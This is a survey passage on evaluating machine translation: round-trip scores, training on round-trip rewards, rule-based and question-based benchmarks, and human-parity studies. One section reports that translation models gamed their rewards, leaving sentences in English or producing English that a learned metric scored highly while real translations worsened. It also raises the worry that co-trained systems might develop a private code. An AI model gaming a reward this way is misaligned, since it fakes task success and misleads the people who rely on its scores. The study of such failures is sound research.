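In the early 2000s, people often tested free translation websites by translating a text into another language and back. Somers (2005), in *Round-Trip Translation*, checked whether people could choose the best website this way. Five online systems each translated four texts and then translated their own output back. The texts, of about 100 sentences each, came from French tourist websites and the proceedings of the European Parliament. Over the 20 round trips, round-trip BLEU and forward BLEU were practically uncorrelated (−0.04). For two of the texts, the system with the best forward score ranked fourth or fifth by round-trip score.

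A second experiment tested whether round trips could show which texts are easy to translate. It used one system, three easy texts (including *Goldilocks and the Three Bears* and some weather forecasts) and three hard ones. The easy texts had somewhat better forward scores, but all six had similar round-trip scores, and the correlation between forward and round-trip scores was −0.31.

Somers blames word-for-word translation, which these systems fell back on when they couldn't analyse a sentence. It often produces nonsense, but it is easy to reverse. One system translated "tit for tat" into the meaningless Portuguese "melharuco para o tat", then back into a perfect "tit for tat". A sentence about a court case, translated into German and back, began "Everyone of which here delighted become us". About two thirds of the original words were still there, so it got a high BLEU score of 0.59 out of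 1.

He concludes that round trips are good for "absolutely nothing", although some of his results are less negative. The correlations were 0.61 and 0.59 when he used an F-score based on matching words. He acknowledges that nobody rated the translations, and that both measures can give high scores to the right words in a senseless order.

### Copied words and paraphrases

Zhuo, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Round-Trip Translation for Machine Translation Evaluation*, argue that the older systems did badly because they copied words they didn't know. If a system leaves "Biotech" in a German sentence, the word counts as an error against the reference, but it returns to English intact. To test this, they built older-style statistical systems for six language pairs and ran one version that copied unknown words and another that dropped them.

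The Pearson correlation between round-trip and forward BLEU was between −0.90 and −1.00 with copying, and 0.99 or 1.00 without it. These correlations look suspiciously strong. Kendall's rank correlation, which depends only on the order of the systems, ranged from −0.40 to 0.20 with copying and from 0.20 to 1.00 without. For German–English without copying, Pearson was 1.00 but Kendall was only 0.20, which suggests that one or two unusual systems produced the near-perfect Pearson result. Still, both measures rose in all six pairs when copying stopped, so copying seems to be part of the explanation. Neural systems copy about half as much, and most of what they copy is names that should stay the same.

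The other part is how the two sentences are compared. *Revisiting Round-Trip Translation for Quality Estimation* (Moon, Cho and Park, 2020) gives the example "We know it won't change students' behaviour instantly", which came back as "We know that it will not change student behavior immediately". Sentence-level BLEU ranked this round trip 1,947th of 1,997. BERTScore, which compares meaning more than spelling, ranked it 1,033rd.

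The human ratings came from WMT's 2019 round, in which all the systems were neural. Google Translate did the back-translation. The table gives the average correlation between a system's score and its human rating.

| Score | Into English (7 language pairs) | Out of English (8 language pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| Round-trip BLEU | 0.60 | 0.22 |
| Round-trip chrF | 0.71 | 0.28 |
| Round-trip BERTScore | 0.79 | 0.65 |
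| Ordinary BLEU, with references | 0.91 | 0.91 |

Neural systems alone therefore did not make the round-trip test reliable. From English into Czech, Lithuanian and Chinese, the neural systems that people preferred tended to get lower round-trip BLEU scores. The correlation with human judgments for Czech was −0.63, compared with 0.26 for a set of mostly statistical systems from 2012. Using BERTScore instead of BLEU raised the figure for the neural systems to 0.47, probably because good translations often come back as paraphrases, which BLEU penalizes.

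Comparing by meaning also made the choice of back-translator less important. With eight back-translators for the same 22 English–German systems, the correlation ranged from 0.51 to 0.85 for round-trip BLEU, but only from 0.91 to 0.95 for a measure that compares representations of whole sentences. The strongest back-translator was not the most useful one. Moon and colleagues suggest that some back-translators repair mistakes, such as by restoring "Kim Jong Un" when the translation has only "Kim".

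These correlations are for whole systems. On single sentences, round-trip BERTScore agreed much less with raters, with average rank correlations of 0.12 into English and 0.27 out of English. The test also generally did worse when only the best systems were compared, so it is better at separating good systems from bad ones than at finding the best.

### Which half of the trip the score describes

A round trip involves two translations, and its score may say more about one than the other. Zhuo and colleagues used round trips from both ends to predict the forward score from language A to language B:

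forward score ≈ W₁ · (round trip from A) + W₂ · (round trip from B) + b

The weights W₁ and W₂ and the constant b came from data that had references. For five systems in ten language pairs from WMT's 2020 round, the predictions had an average correlation of 0.87 with the real forward scores. The average was 0.58 with only the round trip from A and 0.86 with only the one from B.

In a round trip from B, the A-to-B system translates the text back into B, and its output is compared directly with the original. So the score seems better evidence about the translation back than about the translation out. For English to Chinese, the correlation was 0.19 with round trips that start in English and 0.80 with those that start in Chinese. But someone who wants to check an English–Chinese translation of their own text has to start in English.

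Most of these results use reference translations as the standard. In one test, round-trip scores correlated with human ratings of single sentences at 0.22 for Chinese–English and 0.44 for English–German. An established quality-estimation metric reached 0.47 and 0.64, and adding the round-trip scores raised these slightly, to 0.48 and 0.67.

### Round trips with language models

A language model can produce a round-trip translation and also compare it with the original. *M-GATE* (2026), a benchmark for language models, has each model translate 100 English sentences into 29 languages and back. The request to translate back is separate and gives no context, so the model can't copy the original from earlier in the conversation. Both sentences being compared are in English, and the benchmark's developers say recent models can judge these comparisons reliably. They acknowledge that the score doesn't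 separate the quality of the translation out of English from that of the translation back.

Skorobogat, Prabhu and Bethge (2026), in *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss*, test models by having them translate 200 English texts through eight chains of four languages each, such as Swahili, Arabic, Hausa and Amharic, and back into English. Another language model, Grok 4.1 Fast, marks the errors under a version of MQM, and a text passes if it scores at least 80. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, passed 97% of the time on chains of well-resourced languages and 59% on the two chains that include low-resource ones. The next best model passed 32% of the time on those two.

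The main evidence that the benchmark works is a correlation of 0.94 with scores on LMArena, a website where people vote on chatbots' answers. For the same models, a multilingual mathematics test had a correlation of −0.09. But the comparison covers only three models, each in two versions, and with six items a rank correlation of 0.94 means the two rankings differ only by one swap of neighbours. The comparison used simple round trips through seven widely spoken languages, so it doesn't validate the results for Hausa or Amharic. The voters were also judging answers to all sorts of requests, and people can like a model's answers in Korean even if it translates inaccurately.

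Skorobogat and colleagues also tested 60 sentences containing idioms, ambiguous words and other traditional problems for round trips. The models' rankings on these sentences correlated with their rankings on the main benchmark at 0.78 to 0.96, depending on the type of text. They conclude that current models are largely robust to the old problems. However, both rankings come from round trips, so a model that translated an idiom literally at each step and recovered it at the end, as happened with "tit for tat" in 2005, would do well in both.

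### Training on the return journey

Attia and Fikri train translation systems on round-trip scores. They start with the 600-million and 1.3-billion-parameter versions of NLLB-200, a model that translates between about 200 languages. The same model translates in both directions. For each English sentence, it writes four translations into the other language, then translates each back into English four times, which gives 16 reconstructions. The reward for each reconstruction is its similarity to the original sentence, measured by chrF++, a variant of chrF that also counts matching words. Some versions of the reward combine chrF++ with BLEU.

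The training method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares each reward with the others in its group:

advantage = (R − average reward in the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Training makes outputs with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. A penalty stops the model from moving too far from an earlier copy of itself.

Attia and Fikri apply this to the back-translations, so the model learns directly to recover the English but doesn't directly learn which of its four outward translations was best. When the outward translation is wrong, this can reward an inaccurate back-translation. Suppose the model translates "I have a cold" as "Estoy estreñido" ("I am constipated"). Three of its back-translations are "I am constipated", and the fourth is "I have a cold". The first three are accurate translations of the Spanish,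 but only the fourth matches the original sentence. If these four form a group, the fourth gets an advantage of 1.73 and the others get −0.58 each. Training then makes the model more likely to translate "Estoy estreñido" as "I have a cold".

When the outward translation is right, the same procedure teaches the model to understand it better. Because one set of parameters handles both directions, that may also help it write the language. The model's outward translations did improve, at least by chrF++ against human references:

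| Language | 600M, before | 600M, after | 1.3B, before | 1.3B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central Aymara | 24.4 | 28.1 | 26.0 | 28.7 |
| Wolof | 20.7 | 24.0 | 24.7 | 26.7 |
| Dyula | 18.0 | 22.5 | 18.2 | 23.0 |
| Friulian | 45.8 | 47.6 | 49.4 | 50.8 |
| Bhojpuri | 43.1 | 44.0 | 44.3 | 44.8 |
| Russian | 48.8 | 52.8 | 50.1 | 55.2 |

The average gain was 3.0 points for the smaller model and 2.7 for the larger one. (The paper prints higher averages for the untrained models, but they don't match its results for the individual languages.) Ordinary back-translation, which turns text in the other language into extra training pairs, did about as well. It averaged 36.2 and 38.4 after training, against 36.5 and 38.2 for the round-trip method. The round-trip method needs only English text, which is its advantage for a language like Dyula that has little text.

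The extra training used only English text, but NLLB-200 had already learned from human translations, as had the systems in dual learning. The 6,000 English training sentences came from the same collection as the test sentences, so some of the gain may come from the model adapting to that kind of text.

Attia and Fikri measured fluency in the target language with separate language models. It rose slightly in five of the six languages and fell slightly in Bhojpuri. For Russian, the learned metric COMET rose from 0.84 to 0.86. They report no ratings by speakers, and their examples show that the trained model can still get the meaning wrong. It translated an English sentence about keeping dog treats on hand into Friulian that means "I always have the dogs' bells in my hand". Before training, its translation had mentioned houses instead of bells.

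### Other ways for a model to reward itself

*SSR-Zero* (2025) skips the back-translation and rewards the model using its own scores for its translations, with no reference or outside metric. But a model that has wrongly learned that *constipado* means "constipated" will presumably give its own mistake a good score. The paper reports that the model's own scores work well in combination with outside ones. A version trained on both was the best of the open models it compared for translation between English and Chinese.

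*When LLM Meets Tree Search* (2026), a survey, describes TRANS-ZERO, a system that combines round trips with a search through many candidate translations. It translates each candidate further and back, then scores it by the reconstruction most similar to the original. Using the best reconstruction keeps one bad back-translation from lowering a good candidate's score, but it also lets one lucky back-translation raise a bad candidate's score. The similarity measure is BLEURT, a learned metric, so the system depends indirectly on human judgment even though it needs no translations for training.

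The method in *Mending the Holes* also trains on source text alone, but without a round trip. Its reward includes quality estimation, word alignment, and a check on the output language.

### Preventing reward gaming

The easiest way to game a round trip is to leave the sentence in English. A language check can catch this. *MO-GRPO* (2025) gives an idea of how much it can help, although the reward there was not a round trip. After a model was trained to translate into Chinese, 68.7% of its outputs were not in Chinese. Adding a large penalty for the wrong language reduced this to 1.2%. The check doesn't test meaning, so a fluent Chinese sentence on another subject would pass.

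Comparing by meaning made round trips more useful for evaluation, but it worked poorly in training when Attia and Fikri replaced chrF++ with BLEURT for Central Aymara. The model quickly learned to produce English that BLEURT scored highly, while its translations into Aymara got much worse by chrF++ against the references. The same reward hacking occurs with quality-estimation scores. Plain overlap was a safer reward here. In six comparisons, training on chrF++ alone raised the forward score by an average of 2.5 points, and training on BLEU alone raised it by 1.6.

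Another safeguard is to have different systems translate the output back. Zhuo and colleagues tested this in evaluation by adding two word-copying systems to groups of three to five ordinary ones. When each system translated its own output back, the correlation between estimated and actual quality was negative, from −0.30 to −0.40. When every system translated every other system's output back and the researchers averaged the results, the correlation was between 0.92 and 0.98. Copying words evidently works less well with several back-translators than with one.

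For training, the equivalent is a separate back-translator that stays frozen, so training never changes it. The two systems then can't develop a private code together, because one of them can't learn. The forward system can still exploit the back-translator's existing mistakes, such as translating "constipated" as *constipado*. Attia and Fikri couldn't simply freeze their back-translator, because back-translation is the step they train. They would have to reward the outward translations instead.

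### What counted as success

When round trips and human translations disagreed, the researchers trusted the human translations. Zhuo and colleagues call the copying systems adversarial because their round trips are excellent but their translations are poor compared with references. Attia and Fikri treat the BLEURT experiment as a failure for the same reason. If a successful round trip made a translation correct, both results would have been successes. These studies used round trips as an easily obtained signal and relied on references or ratings to show when it could be trusted.

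The long chains of languages come closest to using the round trip as the final standard. Gemini 3 Flash passed only 40% of the time on the chain through Portuguese, Quechua, Spanish and Guarani, and Skorobogat and colleagues take low scores on such chains as a sign of unusable translations. Something clearly went wrong in the failed cases, but the final English doesn't show where in the five translations it happened. A speaker of Quechua could check the translation into Quechua directly.

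Zhuo and colleagues tested their predictions on languages from a collection of 101. They similarly advise anyone who works with a new low-resource language to first check the predictions on a small validation set, which someone who knows the language would have to translate.

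## Tests that check particular content: rules and comprehension questions

Neither a low round-trip score nor a rater's 66 out of 100 shows what went wrong in a translation. Some tests therefore replace "Is this a good translation?" with a narrower question about one piece of content. For "Estoy constipado", the question could be "Does the translation say that the speaker has a cold?" Both "I have a cold" and "I am down with a cold" pass, "I am constipated" fails, and nobody has to decide how many points to deduct for the mistake.

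In *A Challenge Set Approach to Evaluating Machine Translation*, Isabelle, Cherry and Foster (2017) tested English–French systems this way. They wrote 108 short sentences, each built around one difference between the languages. For example, "John misses Mary" becomes "Mary manque à John", with the names swapped. Three bilingual raters answered one yes-or-no question about each translation, and all three gave the same answer for almost 90% of the translations. The results differed from BLEU scores. A lead of 2.3 BLEU points between two systems corresponded to a gain of only 1% on these sentences, while a lead of 0.4 points corresponded to a gain of 21%.

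The disadvantage is that errors elsewhere in the sentence don't count. One of the sentences is "The repeated calls from his mother should have alerted us", and the question is whether the French verb agrees with its subject. It does in one system's version, "devraient nous avoir alertés", so the translation passes. But the French suggests that the calls have presumably alerted us, while the English implies that they didn't.

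### How the Last Translation Benchmark works

The Last Translation Benchmark, which Zouhar and colleagues released in September 2026, applies the idea to 3,456 examples in 109 languages. Each example comes with verification rules. A verification rule is a written condition, specific to one source text, that every correct translation of it must meet. The examples came from 260 contributors, who followed a fixed procedure:

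1. The contributor enters a text that machines might mistranslate and writes a correct translation of it.
2. Up to ten models translate the text.
3. The contributor looks for mistakes in these translations and writes rules against them, in English.
4. A language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, receives the source, one translation and one rule, and answers "pass" or "fail". It repeats this for every translation and rule.
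5. The contributor can submit the example only if the human translation passes every rule and no more than two of the ten machine translations do.
6. Another contributor who is fluent in the languages reviews the example. The reviewer checks that an expert translator could pass with the same information, and that the mistakes are noticeable and significant.

On average, contributors needed ten attempts to find a valid example and wrote 1.8 rules for each one. Most examples are short texts, but 6% involve images, audio or video. Language coverage is uneven, since 87% of the examples have English as the source or target language and 31 languages have only one example each.

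One English–Czech example is "The two new nurses share the 100m men's world record." The nurses must be men, because they hold a men's record. Google Translate, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol all used *sestry*, the plural of *sestra*, which means "sister" as well as "nurse". The contributor's rule is that the word for "nurse" should not be *sestra* or anything similar, because that implies the nurses are women. All three machine translations fail, while the contributor's own passes because it uses the masculine *zdravotníci*.

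However, *zdravotníci* is a broader word for health workers, and the rule doesn't test whether the translation names the right profession. A Czech sentence about two male doctors would also pass. A rule can also be too strict. For an example about submitting a paper to an academic workshop, the rule requires the German word for "paper" to be *Artikel* or *Paper*, not *Papier*. Read literally, this rule excludes *Beitrag*, a common German word for a conference paper.

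### Why the pass rates are low

A translation succeeds only if it passes all of the example's rules, and a system's score is the percentage of its translations that succeed. Zouhar and colleagues tested 29 systems on a subset of 911 text-only examples, with six language models as verifiers. The same six models also scored the translations from 0 to 100 using general descriptions of good and bad translation instead of the rules. The table gives the lowest and highest result among the six models.

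| Translations by | Passed all rules (%) | General quality score |
|---|---|---|
| The human contributors | 90.0–99.9 | 61.9–90.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37.4–43.8 | 72.1–95.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 28.1–36.1 | 76.4–89.7 |
| TranslateGemma | 4.9–8.9 | 57.8–80.5 |
| Google Translate | 1.1–3.7 | 48.3–67.1 |

Without the rules, all six models scored Gemini 3.1 Pro's translations above the human ones. With the rules, Gemini 3.1 Pro was the best system but passed only about 40% of the examples.

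That figure doesn't mean that Gemini mistranslates 60% of ordinary texts. At least eight of the ten models that contributors saw had to fail on each example, so those ten could not average more than about 20%. The 911 examples were also selected partly for their difficulty, and Zouhar and colleagues accordingly call the benchmark a stress test. The examples were also hard for the 19 systems that contributors never saw, the best of which, GPT-5.6 Luna, scored 15% to 23%.

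The human scores are also high because the same person wrote the translation and the rules, and the translation had to pass them. *A Challenge Set for French --> English Machine Translation* (2018) had a similar weakness. Its co-authors judged the systems' answers to their own 506 test sentences, which they admit is "not optimal".

### What the checker knows and the translator doesn't

Suppose raters who don't know the Spanish word *constipado* have to judge English translations of a sentence containing it, and they are given the rule "The translation must say that the speaker has a cold." They couldn't have translated the sentence themselves, but they can now judge any translation of it correctly. Whoever wrote the rule supplied the one fact they were missing, so they only have to read the English.

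Language models benefit in the same way. A model that overlooks the nurses' sex when translating will probably overlook it when rating someone else's translation, but if the rule mentions it, the model only has to check one word.

To test how much this information helps, Zouhar and colleagues also gave it to the language models doing the translating. On average, the models passed 7.2% of the examples without help, 89.8% when they saw the human-written rules before translating, and 12.9% when they first wrote their own rules. Zouhar and colleagues attribute the small gain from self-written rules to the extra reasoning. So the advantage of the human-written rules comes from their content, not from having a checklist. A model that misses the fact that the nurses are men is unlikely to write a rule about it. Some contributors tried to submit rules written by language models, but reviewers typically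 rejected them for being too generic or missing the main difficulty.

Zouhar and colleagues conclude from the 89.8% that models can usually solve these problems but don't recognize them. This is probably true of the nurses, since the models can surely produce masculine Czech words. But many rules contain the answer. A model can follow a rule that *babka* must mean a pastry even if it couldn't have worked that out itself. Other rules, such as one that asks for "a creative pun", leave the translator to find most of the solution. The average combines both kinds of rule, so it doesn't show how often the models could have found the answer themselves once the problem was pointed out.

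A checker that uses extra information also depends on that information being correct and complete. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) describes the same trade-off for language models that grade answers to factual questions. They tend to accept wrong answers when they have no reference answer, but when a reference is all they have, they reject correct answers that it omits.

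### Ratings before and after seeing the rules

Rules made the verdicts depend less on which model gave them. The average correlation between two verifiers' rankings of the systems was 0.87, compared with 0.72 for the general quality scores and 0.35 for five established metrics. Rules also reduced models' bias towards their own translations. Gemma 4 ranked its own translations higher than other models did, by 28% of the length of the ranking when it was a general judge and by only 9% when it was a verifier. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise found comparatively little of this bias on criteria that are easier to verify, though written criteria don't remove it.

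Verifiers can agree with one another and still be wrong, so Zouhar and colleagues also asked 22 people fluent in the relevant languages to rate translations of 317 examples. The raters marked errors and gave scores, first without the rules and then with them.

| Translations by | Average score without rules | Average score with rules |
|---|---|---|
| The human contributors | 81.4 | 90.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.0 | 68.1 |
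| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 63.7 | 52.4 |
| Google Translate | 39.4 | 27.7 |

The human translations' lead over Gemini grew from 4.4 points to 22.7. The seven sets of translations stayed in the same order, which matched the verifiers' order except that two neighbouring systems swapped places. One of the seven was the human set, which the verifiers ranked high because of how the benchmark was built.

The rules may have helped raters notice mistakes they had missed, such as one involving the Czech word for female nurses. They may also have led raters to take a point more seriously. Zouhar and colleagues suggest that raters and contributors may differ over how difficult or important a point is. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because no group rated the translations twice without the rules.

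The change is awkward for the approval definition because the same people gave different verdicts depending on what they had just read, and the definition doesn't specify which verdict counts. On the evidential view, the second rating is better informed if the rules are right.

### Comprehension questions

Another narrow test checks whether a reader of the translation can answer questions about the source. Researchers have given people such tests since at least 1993. *Do LLMs Understand Your Translations?* (Fernandes, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) explains that simple quality ratings replaced most of these tests because writing the questions and checking the answers took too much human work. Language models can now write the questions and check the answers.

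Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025), in *AskQE*, designed a test for English speakers who need to send someone a translation that they can't read. A language model first lists simple facts that follow from the English source, and a second model removes those that contradict it. A third model then writes questions, about three per text, and answers them from the source. Google Translate turns the translation back into English, and the third model answers the same questions from that. The score is the average similarity between the two sets of answers:

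AskQE = (1/N) Σ D(answer from the source, answer from the back-translation)

N is the number of questions, and D can be word F1 or another similarity measure.

Suppose the source is "I have a cold, and the medicine costs 40 euros". The Spanish translation wrongly says that the speaker is constipated and that the medicine costs 400 euros, and Google Translate accurately translates the Spanish back into English.

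| Question | Answer from the source | Answer from the back-translation | Word F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is wrong with the speaker? | a cold | constipation | 0 |
| What does the speaker give the price of? | the medicine | the medicine | 1 |
| How much does it cost? | 40 euros | 400 euros | 0.5 |

The average is 0.5. The two mismatched answers show the English speaker which parts of the translation to worry about, which a single score for the whole sentence would not. But the score still has the faults of overlap. The wrong price gets half a point because both answers contain "euros". And if the model had generated questions only about the medicine, the translation would have scored 1.

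Ki and colleagues argue that a good back-translation system is unlikely to hide an error and will at worst add one, which would only make the test too strict. The round-trip experiments cast some doubt on this, because some back-translators seem to have corrected mistakes in the translation.

The test worked well on errors that Ki and colleagues deliberately introduced into translations of texts about COVID-19. The average F1 was 0.82 for translations with spelling mistakes and 0.50 for those with altered meanings. The difference was much smaller on biomedical translations with errors that professionals had marked, where the average fell only from 0.74 for the mildest errors to 0.69 for critical ones. The best version of AskQE had a rank correlation of 0.265 with the professionals' judgments of single segments, which is weak but higher than the correlations of the three quality-estimation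 scores in the comparison.

Ki and colleagues also simulated the decision whether to use a translation. Software sorted the translations into "accept" and "reject" by their AskQE scores, and 75.8% of these decisions matched the professionals' error marks, compared with 68.9% for the best competing score. However, another method in the same test, which rejected a translation only if more than five answers differed, reached 74.2%. The average text had only 3.4 questions, so this method must have accepted almost every translation, which makes the 75.8% less impressive. No people made decisions in this simulation, but in *Should I Share this Translation?* (2025), tables of questions and answers helped English speakers judge Spanish translations more than highlighted errors did.

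### Questions about literary paragraphs

Fernandes and colleagues built a similar test, TREQA, for paragraphs of literature translated into English. A model can answer the questions directly from the English, so the test doesn't need a back-translation. The correct answers come from a human reference translation or from the foreign-language source. LERC, a learned metric trained on crowd workers' judgments of answers, compares each of the model's answers with the correct one and gives a score from 1 to 5.

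Questions written from the source or reference alone may miss a translation's errors because they can't cover everything. Fernandes and colleagues therefore tried a second version, giving the model the competing translations and having it write questions about places where they might be wrong. They measured how often each method picked the translation that experts preferred, which guessing would do half the time.

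| Method | With a reference (%) | Without a reference (%) |
|---|---|---|
| COMET | 62.2 | 46.1 |
| XCOMET | 61.7 | 55.6 |
| TREQA with GPT-4o, translations hidden | 59.4 | 43.9 |
| TREQA with GPT-4o, translations shown | 65.0 | 56.7 |
| TREQA with Qwen2.5-72B, translations hidden | 64.4 | 57.8 |
| TREQA with Qwen2.5-72B, translations shown | 64.4 | 46.7 |

TREQA's best result with a reference, 65.0%, beats COMET's by only 2.8 points, or five of the 180 paragraphs. Showing the translations helped GPT-4o, but it made Qwen worse when there was no reference. In a second collection, experts had compared human translations with Google Translate's, and the methods had no reference. Every version of TREQA did worse than guessing on that collection's French novels. The best method was to ask another language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to mark errors as an MQM rater would.

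Showing the translations also caused a problem. The model that wrote the questions often copied its "correct" answers from whichever translation came first. With those answers, TREQA did very well when the better translation came first and worse than chance when the worse one did. Fernandes and colleagues largely solved this by having a model answer the questions again using only the reference or the source. Some questions still repeated a translator's mistake, and an accurate translation can't supply a sensible answer to a question like "How long has the speaker been constipated?"

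### How independent the tests are

A verification rule is closer to a claim about the two texts than to a vote on the translation. People choose what the rule tests, but their choice doesn't make it true. If Czechs regularly called male nurses *sestra*, the rule about the nurses would be wrong, even though a contributor wrote it and a reviewer approved it.

Some rules still rely partly on the verifier's judgment. In a Korean example, an apple seller addresses an elderly customer as *halmeoni*, literally "grandmother". The rule allows the English to use a natural form of address such as "ma'am", or none, but not to imply that the two are related. The verifier can check the translation's content for that implication, but must decide as a rater would, by taste, whether "ma'am" sounds natural.

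Some rules also depend more on the target language than others. Zouhar and colleagues had a language model adapt 100 examples to five other target languages. Automatic checks kept 48% of the results, and human reviewers accepted 64% of those. A rule about a Hindi idiom, literally "a difference of nineteen and twenty", works for both English and Czech, because the idiom means a negligible difference whatever the target language. A rule that requires the right Hindi word for a mother's brother is useless for German, which doesn't distinguish a mother's brother from a father's.

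When the conditions are written down in advance, next year's system is tested against the same ones as this year's, so its score doesn't depend on whether the new raters are stricter. If two verifiers disagree, it is about one stated point, which someone who knows Czech can settle. The rules in the Last Translation Benchmark are set in advance only for later translations, since contributors wrote them after seeing what ten models had produced. TREQA's questions are not set in advance when it uses the translations to write them.

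AskQE and TREQA leave less for people to decide, but they rely more on models. A model chooses the questions and supplies the answers that count as correct. If the model treats *constipado* as meaning "constipated", the test will mark the right translation wrong. TREQA also depends on human judgment through LERC, which was trained on people's judgments of answers.

None of these tests can cover a mistake nobody suspects. A contributor has to see that a machine translation is wrong before writing a rule against it. If neither the contributor nor the reviewer knew that *constipado* means "having a cold" in Madrid, the benchmark could even include a rule that requires "constipated", and a system that wrote "I have a cold" would fail.

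## When systems translate better than their raters

Raters, like people who write verification rules, can only act on mistakes they notice. As systems improve, the remaining mistakes get harder to notice, and at some point a system may translate better than the people who judge it. That could mean three things, depending on what the system's translation is compared with.

| Threshold | The translation is better than | Example | What could show it |
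|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | the human translation that serves as the reference | The reference wrongly says "I am constipated", and the system writes "I have a cold" | Raters who know Spanish compare the two |
| Writing | anything the raters would have written | The system turns the Spanish riddle about the bee into an English joke that no rater would have thought of | The raters write their own versions, and others compare them |
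| Recognition | the raters can tell | The system writes "I have a cold", and raters who don't know *constipado* prefer "I am constipated" | Evidence other than these raters' verdicts |

A developer can keep using raters after a system starts translating better than they do, as long as they can still recognize a good translation. Once the system passes the recognition threshold, they no longer can, and their ratings stop tracking quality. A system can pass this threshold for some sentences and some groups of raters but not others. For example, almost any modern system has passed it for raters with only a year of school Spanish.

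### The parity dispute of 2018

In 2018, Hassan and colleagues at Microsoft announced in *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* that their system had caught up with human translators. They counted parity as reached if raters' scores for the machine and human translations did not differ significantly, which was the case on a set of WMT news texts. The result concerned the reference threshold, since the raters compared the system with particular human translations. But scores can also fail to differ because raters miss a real difference between the translations.

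Two replies from the same year suggest that this was part of the explanation. In *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, Läubli, Sennrich and Volk had professional translators compare the same system's translations with human ones. The translators preferred the human ones more strongly when they saw whole documents than when they saw isolated sentences. In *Attaining the Unattainable?*, Toral, Castilho and colleagues pointed out that some of the Chinese texts had been translated from English. They found that the system had not reached parity on texts originally written in Chinese, and that professional translators were better than non-experts at telling human and machine translations apart.

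### Human translations at WMT25 and WMT26

WMT25 avoided some of these problems. Kocmi and colleagues used only texts originally written in the source language and had raters judge translations in the context of a document. The table shows the human translation's rank in each language pair that had one. A range such as 3–4 means that the ratings don't determine the exact rank. Scores are out of 100, except for Japanese–Chinese and English–Korean, which used MQM penalties, where zero is best.

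| Language pair | Raters | Human translation | Best system | Rank of the human translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–Estonian | Professionals | 83.1 | 78.8 | 1 |
| English–Icelandic | Professionals | 87.5 | 77.6 | 1 |
| English–Japanese | Professionals | 89.2 | 85.8 | 1 |
| Japanese–Chinese | Professionals | −3.5 | −4.4 | 1 |
| English–Korean | Professionals | −1.9 | −2.5 | 1–3 |
| English–Chinese | Professionals | 82.1 | 88.4 | 11–13 |
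| English–Czech | University | 84.5 | 88.7 | 3–4 |
| Czech–Ukrainian | University | 90.1 | 92.9 | 4–6 |
| Czech–German | University | 82.8 | 90.7 | 9–12 |
| English–Egyptian Arabic | Crowd | 78.5 | 77.0 | 1 |
| English–Bhojpuri | Crowd | 92.6 | 94.9 | 2–3 |
| English–Maasai | Crowd | 9.6 | 9.8 | 2 |
| English–Ukrainian | Crowd | 87.3 | 90.3 | 5–8 |
| English–Serbian | Crowd | 88.7 | 94.2 | 6 |
| English–Russian | Crowd | 70.5 | 83.4 | 9–11 |

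"Professionals" here means professional translators and, for English–Chinese and English–Japanese, some linguists. "University" means linguists, annotators, researchers and students at Charles University in Prague, and "crowd" means bilingual speakers with a good record on a paid online platform.

Professional raters put the human translation in the top group in five of their six language pairs. The other raters did so in only one of nine, Egyptian Arabic, where many systems had written the wrong variety of Arabic. This fits the 2018 finding that professionals see differences that others miss.

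It is far from proof, though. Different agencies supplied the translations, and systems are probably weaker in Estonian and Icelandic than in Russian or German. English–Chinese is a clear exception, where 39 professionals ranked the human translation 11th to 13th. When Zouhar and colleagues had other professionals rate part of the English–Japanese set, Gemini came out ahead of the human translation. Second place in Maasai means very little, because even the human translation scored below 10 out of 100.

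Where a system won, it beat an agency's translation. Such reference translations contain errors, and Kocmi and colleagues note that they don't necessarily get the editing that a published book or a sworn translation would. The raters didn't write their own translations, so these results can't show that a system has passed the writing threshold.

The 2026 round, WMT26, changes what counts as a human translation. WMT (2026) encourages reference translators to start from machine output and correct it (post-editing), and plans to leave many language pairs without a human reference. *In the Blind* (2026) describes "pseudo-references", built as substitutes for human ones, that WMT26's raters scored as if they were another system's output. A system that beats a post-edited reference or a pseudo-reference hasn't necessarily beaten a person translating from scratch.

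Machine Translate's *WMT26* lists the organizers' account of the human ratings on the conference programme. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) already ranks the human entries using an automatic judge. Post-edited translations had an average rank of 1.3 and came first or second in every language pair they entered. Translations that people wrote from scratch averaged 13.3. The judge's developers suggest that it may score polished text higher, or may score text higher if it began as machine output. They acknowledge that they can't decide between these explanations without human judgments, so the ranks don't show which translations people prefer.

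### What slower raters found

In *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation*, Popov, Negodin and colleagues (2026) tested how much a ranking depends on the raters. They took 497 English segments from the 2024 round of WMT, each with eight Russian translations, one the human reference and the others from seven leading systems. Thirteen professional translators, selected through tests and interviews, rated all the translations under a new protocol called RATE. They gave each error a type and a severity from 1 to 5, then scored the segment's accuracy and fluency separately, each out of 100.

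In-house evaluators also rated the translations under ESA, which WMT's own raters had used. They were native Russian speakers with advanced English, but they didn't need a degree or any experience in translation.

| | WMT's raters | In-house evaluators | Professional translators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median minutes per segment | 0.57 | 2.46 | 6.31 |
| Errors marked per segment | 0.65 | 3.34 | 4.66 |
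| Rank of the human translation by overall score | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Rank of the human translation by MQM penalty | 1 | 4 | 3 |

The professionals' overall score is the average of accuracy and fluency. The human translation's rank among the eight ranged from first to fourth, depending on who rated it and how their ratings were converted into a score. Some of the differences in score are tiny. For example, the professionals gave the human translation 83.94 and a system from the company Dubformer 83.87.

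The slower, professional raters also saw differences between systems that were mostly too small for WMT's raters to recognize in about half a minute per segment. By the overall scores from WMT's raters, seven of the eight systems were statistically indistinguishable on these segments, but the professionals' scores sorted the eight into seven groups.

Separate scores for accuracy and fluency explain much of the disagreement about the human translation.

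| Translation | Accuracy | Fluency |
|---|---|---|
| Dubformer | 83.65 | 84.08 |
| Claude 3.5 | 82.39 | 78.80 |
| Human | 80.81 | 87.08 |
| GPT-4 | 78.12 | 74.81 |

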